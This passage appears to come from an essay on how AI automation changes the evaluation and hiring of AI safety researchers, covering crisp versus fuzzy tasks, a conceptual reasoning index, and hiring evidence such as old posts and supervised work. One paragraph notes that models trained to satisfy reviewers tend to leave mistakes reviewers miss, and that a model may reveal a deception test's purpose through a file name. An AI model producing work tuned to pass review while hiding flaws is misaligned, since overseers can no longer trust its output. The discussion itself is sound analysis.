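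*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. This distinction is more useful here than the one between theory and experiment. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are both crisp. Deciding what the experiment implies about a much more capable model is fuzzy, and people's judgement on such questions may be systematically wrong. A theorist who mainly proves theorems could therefore face automation sooner than an experimenter who is good at interpreting results.

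Being hard to check doesn't make work hard to produce. Redwood Research and Anthropic have tested models' conceptual reasoning directly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three measures:

- how closely a model's ratings of philosophical and AI-related arguments match those of experts (60% of the score);
- whether its stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent (20%);
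- how well it answers questions in decision theory (20%).

In August 2026, the best model scored 73.6 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the practical ceiling is about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024. Models had nearly mastered the decision theory questions, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on the test of judging arguments in about a year. The index doesn't yet measure whether models can produce good arguments of their own, and no part of it involves finding a new research direction. Still, the results give little reason to think conceptual work is permanently safe from automation.

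Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI producing research that people can't judge. Training a model to satisfy human reviewers tends to leave the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to notice. A model may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as giving a test for deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. If this is right, the field will have less need for people who can produce convincing arguments and experiments than for people who can find subtle flaws in them.

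So the interviewees may be right that Connectors will become more valuable, but that doesn't mean demand will grow for people who write many essays. A Connector's ability to tell which new idea is worth two years' work would remain scarce for longer than the ability to think of ten ideas. An experimenter with excellent research taste has much the same ability. In the comments on the interviews, MATS reported that AI companies already wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extreme research taste. MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up, so forecasts based on the same sort of interviews deserve some caution.

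### Evidence that keeps its value

Posts from before ChatGPT's release have become more useful in one respect, because ChatGPT can't have written them. Awuah and colleagues relied on the same fact when they checked Pangram against essays from that period. A selector can also see whether the author's predictions came true and, if not, how the author responded. Old posts probably help theorists more than engineers, since theorists were more likely to publish on the forums in those years. Old public code also predates ChatGPT, but engineers still can't show early work that belongs to an employer. Old work of either kind mostly helps people who were already in the field, since a 22-year-old theorist or engineer has no such record.

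Recent comment threads are less reliable evidence than older ones, because a candidate can now ask a model how to answer an objection. A live conversation is harder to fake. An interviewer could choose a paragraph from a post, change one of its assumptions and ask what follows, or choose a function in a repository and ask what would break without it. Someone who used a lot of AI but understands the result will do well, as they should. These conversations favour people who think quickly aloud, so engineers should be able to answer by changing the code instead of explaining it.

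Supervised work keeps the most value as evidence, particularly for engineers. Hume says performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work, and simplifying Claude's code, none of which is easy to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. A mentor who works with a fellow for three months has both, and can see when the fellow distrusts a model's result, what they check, and whether they were right.

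That helps only the people who get a place. If essays, repositories and unsupervised tests all become less informative, employers will have even more reason to choose people their colleagues already know, and outsiders of both kinds will find it harder to get in. Programmes could offset this with short supervised exercises in which everyone can use the same AI tools. They might give theorists a plausible AI-written threat model and engineers a plausible AI-written experiment, each with a serious hidden flaw that current models usually miss, and watch how candidates look for it. They would need to create new flaws for every round and test them on the latest models first.
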